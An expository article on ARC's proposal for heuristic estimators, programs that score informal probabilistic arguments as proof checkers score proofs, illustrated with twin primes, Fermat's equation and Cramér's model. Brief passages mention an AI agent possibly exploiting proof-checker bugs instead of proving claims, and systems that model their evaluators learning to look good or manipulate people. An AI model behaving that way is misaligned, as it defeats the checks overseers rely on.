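# Heuristic arguments as machine-checkable evidence for claims without proofs

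## Judges that are programs, and claims that have no proof

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity, or how likely a claim is to be true, using valid deduction and one kind of guess, which is that things are independent until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians and physicists often reason this way, but informally, and a person has to judge whether a given argument is good. Since 2022, a small line of research has tried to develop a program that would evaluate heuristic arguments much as existing programs check proofs.

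Most of this research comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what their developers intend. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) set out the problem. In its post announcing the paper, ARC called the problem central to its work on "eliciting latent knowledge". A typical task in that work is to find out whether a model predicts a smiling face on camera because a smiling person will be in the room or because someone will have tampered with the camera.

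### What a proof checker decides

A proof checker is a program that takes a formal statement φ and a purported proof π and accepts only if every step of π is valid. Christiano and colleagues write it as a function V(φ, π) that outputs true if π proves φ, false if π disproves φ, and "?" if π does neither. An output of "?" gives no information about whether φ is true. The statement may be false, it may be true but π is a flawed proof, or it may be true with a proof that nobody has found. V can be fast and simple because it doesn't search for proofs.

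Lean, the checker that matters most for recent news, is a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software and that mathematicians later adopted. A small piece of code called the kernel checks the proofs. Kernels can have bugs, so Lean's developers recommend that users also run each proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that a short spike of bugs turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, though Breitner had not seen one try without being told to. He responded with con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

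A verdict from V concerns φ exactly as written, so however good the checker is, people must still judge whether φ captures what they wanted to know. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line example. Someone states in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, and names the statement Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is trivially false, with a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 as a counterexample. Lean still compiles it without an error, because writing down a false statement breaks no rule.

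### Why anyone wants a program as judge

Interest in such programs outside mathematics comes partly from a proposal called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and training rewards the one the judge favours. Its proponents hope that a judge who knows less than either debater can still pick the right answer, since each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The judge is usually a person or a model trained to predict a person's decision.

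Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2019 that safety research should put more effort into AI systems that do not model people. A system that models its evaluators can learn what looks good to them as well as what is good, so their approval becomes weaker evidence of quality. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits. A bug or design error could also easily lead such a system to manipulate people.

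Their example is a system that designs a city's transit network. A design that looks good to the planners probably is good if the system knows a lot about transit and little about people, but that conclusion is less reliable if the system knows a lot about the planners. They list debate among the approaches that have a human model built in, and suggest that some of its technical results might carry over if "a purely algorithmic, independent system" supplied the feedback. Such a system is a computational judge, a program that replaces a person in deciding what the submitted arguments establish.

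This argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and Kumar and Garrabrant do not present it as decisive. They concede that somebody must first turn a useful task into a precise one that makes no reference to human judgement, which is hard, and that even abstract puzzles leak information about their designers. With a computational judge, a debater would still have whatever it had learned about people from human-written training text, but that knowledge would not help it get an invalid proof past a kernel.

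A proof checker is the obvious candidate for the job. The difficulty is how often it would have to return "?".

### Open conjectures

Some precise claims have resisted proof for a long time. Christiano and colleagues opened their 2022 paper with the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe it, but nobody has a proof, so V returns "?" for every one of those reasons.

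AI systems have begun to prove claims on this list. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. He had found the proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's expert-vetted version of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded a separate round of checks at MIT, in which all 175,187 modules compiled and the main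 theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

No person judged the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the ordinary sense; a program checked it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is too long for any human to check. In IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it. The proof is a strong example of a program settling a claim when people cannot read the proof themselves.

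The other AI-written proofs of 2026 are harder to count. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many with Lean code attached. Xena looked at 290 theorems that came with code and found around 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. As of 12 November, nobody had finished the basic tests on many of the rest. Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem and the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups concern results that mathematicians had already proved, so they do not shorten the list. The list has therefore lost one very famous entry and an uncertain number of lesser ones, and V's answer has not changed for the entries that remain.

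### Functions without structure

A better prover might eventually prove an open conjecture, but some other claims probably have no proof. Explaining why requires some basic probability theory.

The expected value of a quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. If X is 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, then E[X] = 1/2. The variance is the expected squared distance of X from E[X]. That distance is 1/2 whichever way the coin lands, so the variance is 1/4. Two quantities X and Y are independent if knowing the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other, and in that case E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. For example, if Y is defined in the same way for a separate fair coin, XY is 1 only when both coins land heads, so E[XY] = 1/4 = E[X]E[Y]. If Y is instead a second reading of the same toss, XY equals X, so E[XY] = 1/2.

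Christiano and colleagues consider a function f that assigns a number to each of 1, 2, 3 and so on by a fixed rule with no usable structure, and the claim that its running average, (f(1) + … + f(n))/n, stays above 0.01. For example, suppose that f returns only 0 or 1, each about half the time, by a rule as scrambled as an encryption routine, and that a computer has already confirmed the claim for every n up to 1,000. Each value of f is fixed rather than random, so the claim is either true or false.

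But suppose the outputs behave like independent fair coin flips. For the average of n flips to be 0.01 or less, at least 99% of them must land tails, and the chance of that is below 2^(−0.9n). Adding up these chances for every n beyond 1,000 gives less than one in 10^270, so the claim is almost certainly true.

A proof would have to cover every n, so it would have to rule out the possibility that, from some enormous n onwards, f returns almost nothing but zeros for long enough to drag the average down. If a function has structure, that structure might rule this out. But the only way to learn a value of f is to compute it, and no finite amount of computing covers infinitely many values. So there is probably no proof, and V would return "?" forever, no matter who or what wrote the arguments. This conclusion is itself a heuristic judgement, since somebody could still discover structure in f.

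### How a network behaves on most inputs

The claims that matter for AI concern finite objects. The simplest of these is a Boolean circuit, which is a fixed sequence of operations such as AND, OR and XOR (exclusive or) that turns input bits into an output bit. For example, the circuit C computes (z₁ AND z₂) OR z₃. It outputs 1 on the four inputs with z₃ = 1 and on (1, 1, 0), which makes five of the eight possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, C outputs 1 with probability 5/8.

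A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network in which each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. This function is very often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A network with two inputs and two hidden units can compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and equals XOR when both inputs are 0 or 1. A person chose these weights, and it is easy to prove what the network does. In a trained network, an automatic procedure adjusts up to billions of weights until the outputs score well, and it is not designed to make a proof possible.

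A typical claim about such a network is that fewer than one in a million inputs, drawn from some stated distribution, lead to a harmful output. If a program defines "harmful", this is as precise as any theorem. Unlike the claim about f, it has a proof in principle if it is true. Computers store numbers as bits, so the network is a large circuit with finitely many inputs, and V could accept a complete list of its outputs. But with 256 input bits, the list would have about 10^77 entries, and we have no proof short enough to write down. For complex questions like those in machine learning, Christiano and colleagues "expect formal proof to be impossible". This is not a theorem, but it is a reasoned expectation, because a proof has to rule out every coincidence among the network's parts that could make the claim false, including those that nobody has any reason to suspect.

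In practice people test networks on random inputs. To estimate an expected value by random sampling, they draw N inputs independently, run the function on each and average the outputs. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so 1/ε² samples give a squared error of about ε² times the variance. For the circuit C the variance is 5/8 × 3/8, or about 0.23. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 samples give a typical error of about 0.005. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The size of the circuit affects only how much computation each run takes, which is a large part of why sampling is so hard to improve on.

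Sampling is usually good enough for a claim about what happens on 99% of inputs, but it does badly with rare events. If a system fails on one input in a billion, it takes roughly a billion samples to expect to see one failure. Christiano and colleagues give an extreme case. Distinguishing a probability of 2^(−256) from one of 2^(−512) takes about 2^256 samples, but for many circuits an argument from the circuit's structure can do it with exponentially less work.

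That kind of argument is not a proof, so V would return "?" for it too. ARC proposes replacing V with a heuristic estimator, a program that always returns a best guess and revises it as it receives more arguments.

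## The presumption of independence in ordinary mathematics

A program that always returns a guess needs a rule for the common case where it has separate estimates of how likely A and B are but no information about how they are related. Christiano and colleagues propose multiplying the estimates, so that P(A and B) ≈ P(A)P(B), or for quantities, E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]. They call this the presumption of independence. It is only a default and does not assert that A and B are independent. The argument for it is that, without information about how they are related, there is no more reason to think that A makes B more likely than that A makes B less likely.

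Number theory has a long record of where the presumption works and where it fails.

### Twin primes

The simplest example is the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs (x, x + 2) in which both numbers are prime. By the prime number theorem, a random number x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of x + 2. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are prime, but if we presume the two events are independent, it is about 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² pairs with x up to N. This number grows without limit as N grows. If we also presume that different pairs are independent of each other, the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1.

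The method gives each x between 10,000 and 10,100 about a 1 in 100 chance of starting a pair, so we should expect about one pair in that range. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. A coin that lands heads 1% of the time gives four or more heads in 100 tosses about 2% of the time, so the four pairs could be luck, but part of the excess has a reason.

If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, works out this correction one prime at a time. Both x and x + 2 are odd half the time, whereas independence would give a quarter, so the estimate needs a factor of 2. Neither is a multiple of 3 only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. That happens a third of the time, against 4/9 under independence, which gives a factor of 3/4. For 5 the factor is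 15/16, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. The product of the factors starts at 2, falls to 1.5 and then 1.41, and converges to about 1.32.

The corrected estimate is therefore about 30% higher than N/(ln N)². With the correction and a more exact value of ln 10,000, the expected number of pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 rises to about 1.6, and the estimated chance of four or more is about 7%. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters once N is large. Their formula agrees well with computed counts, but no one has proved it.

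Mathematicians have proved much less than the estimate predicts. They have shown that some fixed gap between primes recurs infinitely often, and they have been lowering the upper limit on that gap toward the 2 that the twin prime conjecture requires. According to Chip's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), Yitang Zhang proved a limit of 70 million in 2013, others lowered it to 246 the following year, and it stayed there until the summer of 2026, when a mathematician named Stadlmann reached 240 after about two years of work. Within three days the company Axiom had used her ideas to reach 212, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 186.

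### Chance and overlooked structure

The only pair of primes (x, x + 1) is (2, 3), because one of x and x + 1 is always even. Yet the same reasoning predicts about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. In Pintz's scheme, the correction factor for the prime 2 is 0 here instead of 2, which makes the whole estimate 0.

Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two ways an estimate can be wrong. It can be wrong by chance, since the range from 10,000 to 10,100 might have contained no twin primes, or four. It can also be wrong because it left out some structure, which makes it defeasible, meaning open to revision when someone points that structure out. The stated probability covers only chance. The argument about (x, x + 1) gave a probability of 1 for a false claim even though its arithmetic was correct.

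So both conjectures get a probability of 1, but they deserve very different levels of trust. People have searched for a long time for connections between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime", and those they have found change the estimate by a constant factor. That search is a good reason to believe the twin prime conjecture, but the probability doesn't reflect it. Jenner (2022) writes in *ARC paper* that finding a connection that matters should lead to a more sophisticated heuristic argument, possibly with a different conclusion.

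The mathematician Terence Tao described both halves of this practice in a 2012 blog post, from which Christiano and colleagues take the twin prime example. His "basic heuristic" is that if events have no obvious reason to be strongly correlated, we should expect them to behave as if they were independent. His "advanced heuristic" is that if events have some obvious correlation but no other suspected ones, we should expect them to be independent once we hold fixed whatever causes the correlation. The correction for twin primes applies the advanced heuristic by holding fixed the remainders that x leaves on division by small primes and treating everything else as independent.

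Christiano and colleagues do not propose any change to these rules. A mathematician applying them has to judge what counts as an obvious reason, and a program can't apply them until someone defines the term precisely.

### Fermat's equation

Fermat's Last Theorem is a useful test because we know that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The heuristic argument for the theorem uses the presumption of independence three times.

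For n = 4 and a = 6, a solution of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with b at most 6 requires x = 6⁴ + b⁴ to be a fourth power. Such an x lies between 1,297 and 2,592, which gives 1,296 candidates. Six candidates have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, one for each b, and one candidate is a fourth power, 7⁴ = 2,401. If we presume that these two properties are independent, a random candidate has both with probability (6/1,296) × (1/1,296), or about 1 in 280,000. This can't be the true proportion, which is either 0 or 1 in 1,296. It is a best guess made without knowing where the powers fall. If we also presume that the candidates are independent of each other, the chance that at least one has both properties is about 0.5%.

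For general a and n, there are aⁿ candidates. Of these, a have the form aⁿ + bⁿ and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a are nth powers. The chance of a solution for a given a is therefore about (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2). The last step is to presume that different values of a are independent and combine their chances. Everything now depends on how fast these chances shrink. For n = 4 they shrink like 1/a², which has a finite sum. For n = 3 they shrink like 1/a, and the sum of 1/a grows forever, though very slowly. Christiano and colleagues obtain these probabilities that a solution exists:

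| Exponent n | Estimated probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.14% |
| all n ≥ 6 together | 0.005% |

They then revise the figure for exponent 4 as a careful person would, by looking for things the first estimate ignored.

The first case is a = 6. The difference 7⁴ − 6⁴ is 1,105, which is between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296 and so isn't a fourth power. Ruling out a solution there lowers the estimate from 2.8% to 2.3%. This outcome already had a 99.5% chance under the argument, so the revision doesn't reflect any deep structure.

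The next revision comes from common factors. If k > 1 divides both a and b in a solution, dividing everything by k gives a smaller solution. So if we search upwards and have found no solution yet, we only need to consider candidates that share no factor with a. On average these are 6/π², or about 61%, of the candidates, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%.

Numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴, and to a lesser extent fourth powers, are also more common near the bottom of the range. This makes a coincidence about 18% more likely and raises the estimate to 1.7%.

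Finally, every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5. As a result, if 5 does not divide a, the two properties coincide only 4/5 as often as independence would suggest. If 5 does divide a, every sum and every fourth power still under consideration leaves remainder 1, so the properties coincide four times as often as independence would suggest. Averaged over the candidates, the factor is 4/3, so the estimate becomes 2.2%. Other divisors call for similar adjustments, some of which raise the estimate while others lower it.

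After four corrections, two down and two up, the estimate is close to where it started. Checking more small cases would lower it much faster than studying correlations further. Under the uncorrected formula, if there were no solution for any a up to about 2,000, the probability of one arising by chance at a larger a would be roughly 0.01%, which doesn't account for solutions that exist for some other reason.

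### A wrong certainty and a right one

For exponent 3, the argument gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists, but there is none. The formula gives an expected total of about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none, which would have a probability of about 5% if the estimate were right. The search alone would therefore have raised some suspicion about the estimate but not refuted it.

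A piece of algebra refutes it. An identity turns any solution of a³ + b³ = c³ into another, larger solution that isn't just a multiple of the old one, so values of a that the argument treated as independent are tightly linked. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, then there are none at all, and the probability of a solution goes from 1 to 0. This identity is far from obvious, but mathematicians knew it centuries before anyone proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

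The same kind of structure can also produce extra solutions. The equation a³ + b³ = 9c³ has the solution 2³ + 1³ = 9 × 1³, and similar algebra generates infinitely many others from it if we allow negative numbers, beginning with 20³ + (−17)³ = 9 × 7³. For cubic equations of this type, the simple estimate is reasonable as an average, but individual equations tend to have either far more solutions than estimated or hardly any.

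Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. There are about A³ ways to choose a, b and c up to A, and about one in every 4A³ numbers around A⁴ is a fourth power. Each doubling of A therefore adds roughly the same small amount to the expected number of solutions, so the total grows without limit but very slowly, as it does for Fermat's equation with exponent 3. This heuristic argument gives infinitely many solutions, which contradicts Euler's conjecture. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988, and the smallest counterexample, which Roger Frye found by computer, is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

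In both cases the method gave a probability of 1 based on a slowly growing sum, and small searches found no solutions. Nothing in the calculation shows which of the two results was wrong. Christiano and colleagues regard the failure as peculiar to a³ + b³ = c³ and say that the simple argument is typically correct when it predicts a small number of solutions, but they give no count to support this.

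### Random models of the primes

One way to make such reasoning more precise is to replace the primes with a random set and prove things about that set. In 1936, Harald Cramér proposed including each number n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. If a statement holds for this random set with probability 1, that is some reason to believe it holds for the primes. Mathematicians then have to presume independence only once, when setting up the model, and the rest is ordinary proof.

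The model has had successes. With probability 1, the number of members up to x stays within about √x of a standard formula (more exactly, within x^(1/2+ε) for any ε above 0, once x is large enough). *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) notes that the same statement about the actual primes is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean-checked proof of November 2026 therefore confirmed what this coin-toss model had suggested for 90 years. The model also gives a largest gap of about (ln x)² between neighbouring members up to x. Among the primes up to 10¹⁸, the largest gap relative to (ln x)² is 1,132, or 92% of that value.

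Cramér's model also has obvious defects. Unlike the primes, about half the members of his random set are even, and the set contains infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers. Mathematicians knew this and corrected for it by hand, as with twin primes, but they trusted the model on larger-scale questions, such as how many primes lie in an interval.

In 1985, Helmut Maier proved that Cramér's model gives the wrong prime count for some short intervals. Under the model, for any fixed λ above 2, an interval of length (ln x)^λ starting at x contains about (ln x)^(λ−1) primes, with a percentage error that tends to zero as x grows. Maier proved that for every such λ, the true count is above this estimate by at least a fixed percentage for some arbitrarily large x, and below it by at least a fixed percentage for others. Pintz writes that people had trusted the model on suitable problems for 50 years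 and that Maier's theorem came as a great surprise.

The cause is again divisibility by small primes. For example, 210 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7, and every number from 2 to 10 is divisible by at least one of these primes. The same is true of the 2nd to the 10th number after any multiple of 210, so none of them is prime. For the product of many more primes, some stretches just after its multiples contain noticeably more numbers without small factors than average, and others contain noticeably fewer. Maier showed that the primes follow the same pattern. The necessary facts about numbers without small factors had been in print since 1937, and Pintz argues that a corrected version of the model could have led people to expect the irregularities much earlier. Related failures have kept appearing, and *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023), for example, extends Maier's result to patterns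 such as four equally spaced primes.

Andrew Granville repaired Cramér's model by first discarding every number with a small prime factor and then choosing at random among the rest. Banks and colleagues went further and built a random set by removing one randomly chosen remainder class for each prime up to a limit. Both models predict that the largest gap between consecutive primes up to x is at least about 1.12 (ln x)², while Cramér's predicts (ln x)². We can't tell from the known primes which prediction is right.

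Pintz also describes a defect that this type of repair cannot fix. Count the primes up to x with each prime p weighted by ln p. In Cramér's model the typical error in this count is of order √(x ln x), but if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, the real average error is only of order √x, as Cramér proved in 1920, before he proposed the model. If the hypothesis is false, the real error is sometimes much larger than in the model, so the model is wrong in either case. Pintz shows that every model whose members are chosen independently has this problem, unless the set they are chosen from is already almost exactly the set of primes.

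### Why a list of models is not a method

Christiano and colleagues object, for several reasons, to giving a program a long list of random models and letting it look up the right one. Each model covers a narrow range of questions, and people decide informally which questions those are. Maier's theorem shows that even experts can misjudge this. Even where a model applies, its answers need corrections, such as the extra 30% for twin primes, and nobody has a rule for which corrections to allow. If the program accepted any proven property of the primes and then treated the primes as a random set with that property, someone could get the estimate they wanted by choosing from the endless supply of true facts about the primes.

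Many good heuristic arguments don't use such models. For example, we can estimate the chance that some 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with 256 bits of output, makes every output bit 0. If we trace the calculation and presume at each step that the inputs to that step are independent, each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a given input produces all zeros with probability 2^(−256). There are 2^256 inputs, so if these are independent too, the probability that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A similar case in physics is 15 balls that start out in random directions from the left half of a frictionless pool table. Tracking them exactly is hopeless, but treating them as independent gives a 50% chance that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds.

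To estimate how widely the presumption applies, Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that an expert could probably do so for more than 90%. Cramér's model supports about 30% of the conjectures, and arguments like the one for Fermat's equation support about 6%. Another 40% or so need an argument devised for the particular problem.

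They add that these figures "should not be taken too seriously". They judged their own arguments without a formal standard that might have limited their bias, and they could not measure how often an equally convincing argument could be found for a false conclusion. Because nobody knew the answers, the 75% measures how often the arguments were persuasive, not how often they were correct. This kind of reasoning may also work unusually well in number theory.

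Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents about 4,000 problems and claims solutions to at least 372 of them, including 127 with formal code. If those solutions hold up, researchers could compare them with the conclusions of heuristic arguments. The comparison would be fair only if the people who wrote those arguments had not yet seen the solutions.

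## The heuristic estimator: a checker that returns a number

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes inputs like those of the proof checker V but always outputs a number. Its inputs are a formal expression Y that defines a number and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ. The output is a best guess of Y given those arguments, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ), or G(Y | Π) if Π is the whole set. For a statement φ, Y is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, so the output is a probability that φ is true.

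V needs only one proof because a valid proof settles the question, but G needs a set of arguments because later arguments can overturn earlier ones. For Fermat's equation with exponent 3, G should output about 1 for "a solution exists" when given only the counting argument, and 0 once someone adds the algebraic refutation.

Like V, G doesn't search for arguments, so its estimates can only be as good as the arguments that people or other programs submit. Even arithmetic has to come from an argument. G(4 | Π) must be 4, but G(2 × 2 | Π) may be something else unless an argument in Π carries out the multiplication. With no arguments, G returns a default estimate, which may be very poor. One simple default treats "every x has this property" as a long list of independent claims and multiplies their probabilities, so almost every statement of this form gets probability 0.

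### Checked steps and presumed ones

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate the intended behaviour with Y, the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone computes these twenty digits, each could be anything from 0 to 9. These values average 4.5, so G should estimate Y as 20 × 4.5 = 90. Let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the digit for √101 is 5, and likewise for the others. With each new proof, G should replace one 4.5 with the actual digit and leave the rest alone.

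| Digits proved | Calculation | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 | 90 |
| √101 to √104 | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + 16 × 4.5 | 91 |
| all twenty | 5 + 4 + 1 + 9 + … + 0 + 2 + 1 | 78 |

The argument π₁₀₁ could rest on the claim that 10.049875² < 101 < 10.049876². A program can check this by multiplying out, which gives about 100.999988 and 101.000008, and it can also check the additions. It would assume that each uncomputed digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and that knowing the digit for √101 doesn't help predict the other nineteen. G never checks that the digits lack a pattern. If they have one, somebody has to point it out by submitting an argument.

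The same division applies to the SHA-256 argument. G would check what each component of the circuit does to independent, evenly distributed inputs, and would presume only that the inputs are independent.

An argument can also give partial information. A cruder calculation might show only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, which leaves 5, 6, 7 and 8 as possible digits. Their average is 6.5, so the estimate of Y should become 92.

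The true sum is 78, so the first proof moved the estimate slightly further from the truth even though it was valid. Such bad luck is unavoidable, so Christiano and colleagues do not require every argument to improve the estimate. The gap between 90 and 78 is also unremarkable, since the sum of twenty random digits typically misses 90 by about 13. Deliberate selection can distort the estimate more than luck does. Someone who submitted proofs for only the four digits above 7 would push it to 106.

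### Six requirements

There are two standard demands on a proof checker. It must never accept a proof of a false statement, and it must accept every valid proof in its language. Neither carries over to G, because a good guess can be wrong. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed six requirements instead, two of which they could state only informally:

- Constants: G(c | Π) = c for every number c.
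- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π) for all numbers a and b.
- Respect for proofs: for any proof that X ≥ 0 there is a corresponding argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every set Π that contains π.
- Irrelevant arguments (informal): adding an argument that has no bearing on X does not change G(X | Π).
- Repetition and order: submitting an argument twice, or submitting the arguments in a different order, does not change the output.
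- Presumption of independence (informal): if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)G(Y | Π).

Respect for proofs makes G a generalization of V. Together with the first two requirements, it ensures that G's estimates satisfy any bound whose proof has a corresponding argument in Π. For example, a proof that Y ≤ 10 is also a proof that 10 − Y ≥ 0, so with the corresponding argument in Π, G(10 − Y | Π) is at least 0. By linearity and the rule for constants, G(10 − Y | Π) equals 10 − G(Y | Π), so G(Y | Π) is at most 10. Similarly, if someone submits a proof that X and Y are equal, G must give X and Y the same estimate.

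Most of the difficulty is in the informal requirements, which use phrases like "no bearing on X" and "no reason to think" that are as undefined as the "obvious reason" in Tao's heuristics. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements, and they did not claim meeting all six would be enough.

They give an example of a bad estimator that is easy to write. It accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds as arguments, and it outputs the midpoint between the best lower bound and the best upper bound. This works perfectly on the digit sum, which is provably between 0 and 180, with midpoint 90. Once we know the first digit is 5, the sum is between 5 and 176, with midpoint 90.5. Once we know all twenty digits, both bounds are 78.

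The midpoint estimator can violate linearity when it estimates products. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, and the other three are 0. The only bounds we can prove for each product on its own are 0 and 1, so the midpoint estimator outputs 1/2 for each. These estimates add up to 2, but the estimator outputs 1 for the sum of the four products, because that sum is provably 1. Treating A and B as independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 gives 1/4 for each product, and these estimates do add up to 1.

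### The acceptance test

An estimator might meet general requirements like these and still reject good arguments, or accept bad ones. Christiano and colleagues therefore also propose a test that uses examples. Each example consists of an expression X, a value μ, and an informal argument that X is about μ. G passes if there is some formal version π of the informal argument such that

G(X | Π) ≈ μ for every set Π that contains π.

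The other arguments in Π can be anything, including ones that an adversary wrote to mislead G. V automatically has the corresponding property, because no additional text can undo a valid proof.

How close the estimate must stay to μ depends on the example. For SHA-256, arguments that adjust the estimate by about 2^(−256) are easy to find. An argument that correctly changed it by 2^(−128) would be a major development in cryptography, so an argument that moved G's output that far would almost certainly be spurious. For twin primes, any correction that still mattered for very large N would contradict the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture.

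This reasoning only works for examples where experts would be very surprised by a large revision. If someone had put the counting argument for a³ + b³ = c³ on the list before anyone noticed the algebra that refutes it, G could have passed the test only by ignoring a correct argument. So people still have to judge which informal arguments are good enough to serve as examples, and their mistakes can make the test wrong.

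A program could also pass any fixed list of examples by storing the answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest judging G on examples its designers have not seen, and planned to keep a large private set. An alternative is to require that G be simple. Christiano and colleagues expected number theory alone to be a hard test, and believed that any fully precise estimator available at the time would also accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

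### What a fast program can satisfy

In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) proved that, for Boolean circuits, a fast algorithm can satisfy versions of two requirements at once, linearity and respect for proofs. The algorithm estimates p(C), the fraction of inputs on which a circuit C outputs 1. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input.

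Neyman's version of linearity requires the estimate for C to equal the average of the estimates for C with an input bit set to 0 and with that bit set to 1. In the circuit (z₁ AND z₂) OR z₃, setting z₃ to 1 gives a circuit that always outputs 1, and setting z₃ to 0 leaves z₁ AND z₂, which outputs 1 a quarter of the time. If G outputs 1 and 1/4 for these two circuits, it must output 5/8 for the original.

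His version of respect for proofs covers linear inequalities, such as p(C₁) + p(C₂) ≤ 1. It leaves out some other facts because a reasonable best guess need not satisfy them. For example, if someone proves that p(C) is either below 1/3 or above 2/3, without showing which, 1/2 is still a reasonable best guess even though it cannot be the true value.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Check each submitted argument as V would, and keep the valid proofs of linear inequalities.
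2. Add the equations that must hold among circuits that differ only in which input bits someone has fixed.
3. Find numbers that satisfy all of these inequalities and equations at once. Such numbers always exist, because the true probabilities satisfy them, and linear programming finds a solution quickly.
4. Extend the solution, in a way that preserves linearity, to whichever circuit the user asked about.

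With the right proofs, the output can be quite informative. Neyman tested an estimation method on 10,000 random formulas, each with ten variables and five clauses. A clause looks like "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", and an input satisfies the formula if it satisfies all five. If we average over every way of placing the "not"s, the fraction of inputs that satisfy the formula is exactly (7/8)⁵, or about 0.51. For each variable, the method works out how much this average changes if we fix the "not"s on that variable to match the actual formula. It then adds the ten changes to the original average. The resulting estimates explained 78% of the variance in the true fractions. Neyman's algorithm returns the same estimates if someone submits proofs of all these averages.

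But the algorithm discards every argument that isn't a proof. If it has no proofs, it returns 0 for every circuit. If the proofs allow many solutions, step 3 picks one arbitrarily. So it satisfies both requirements without capturing the presumption of independence.

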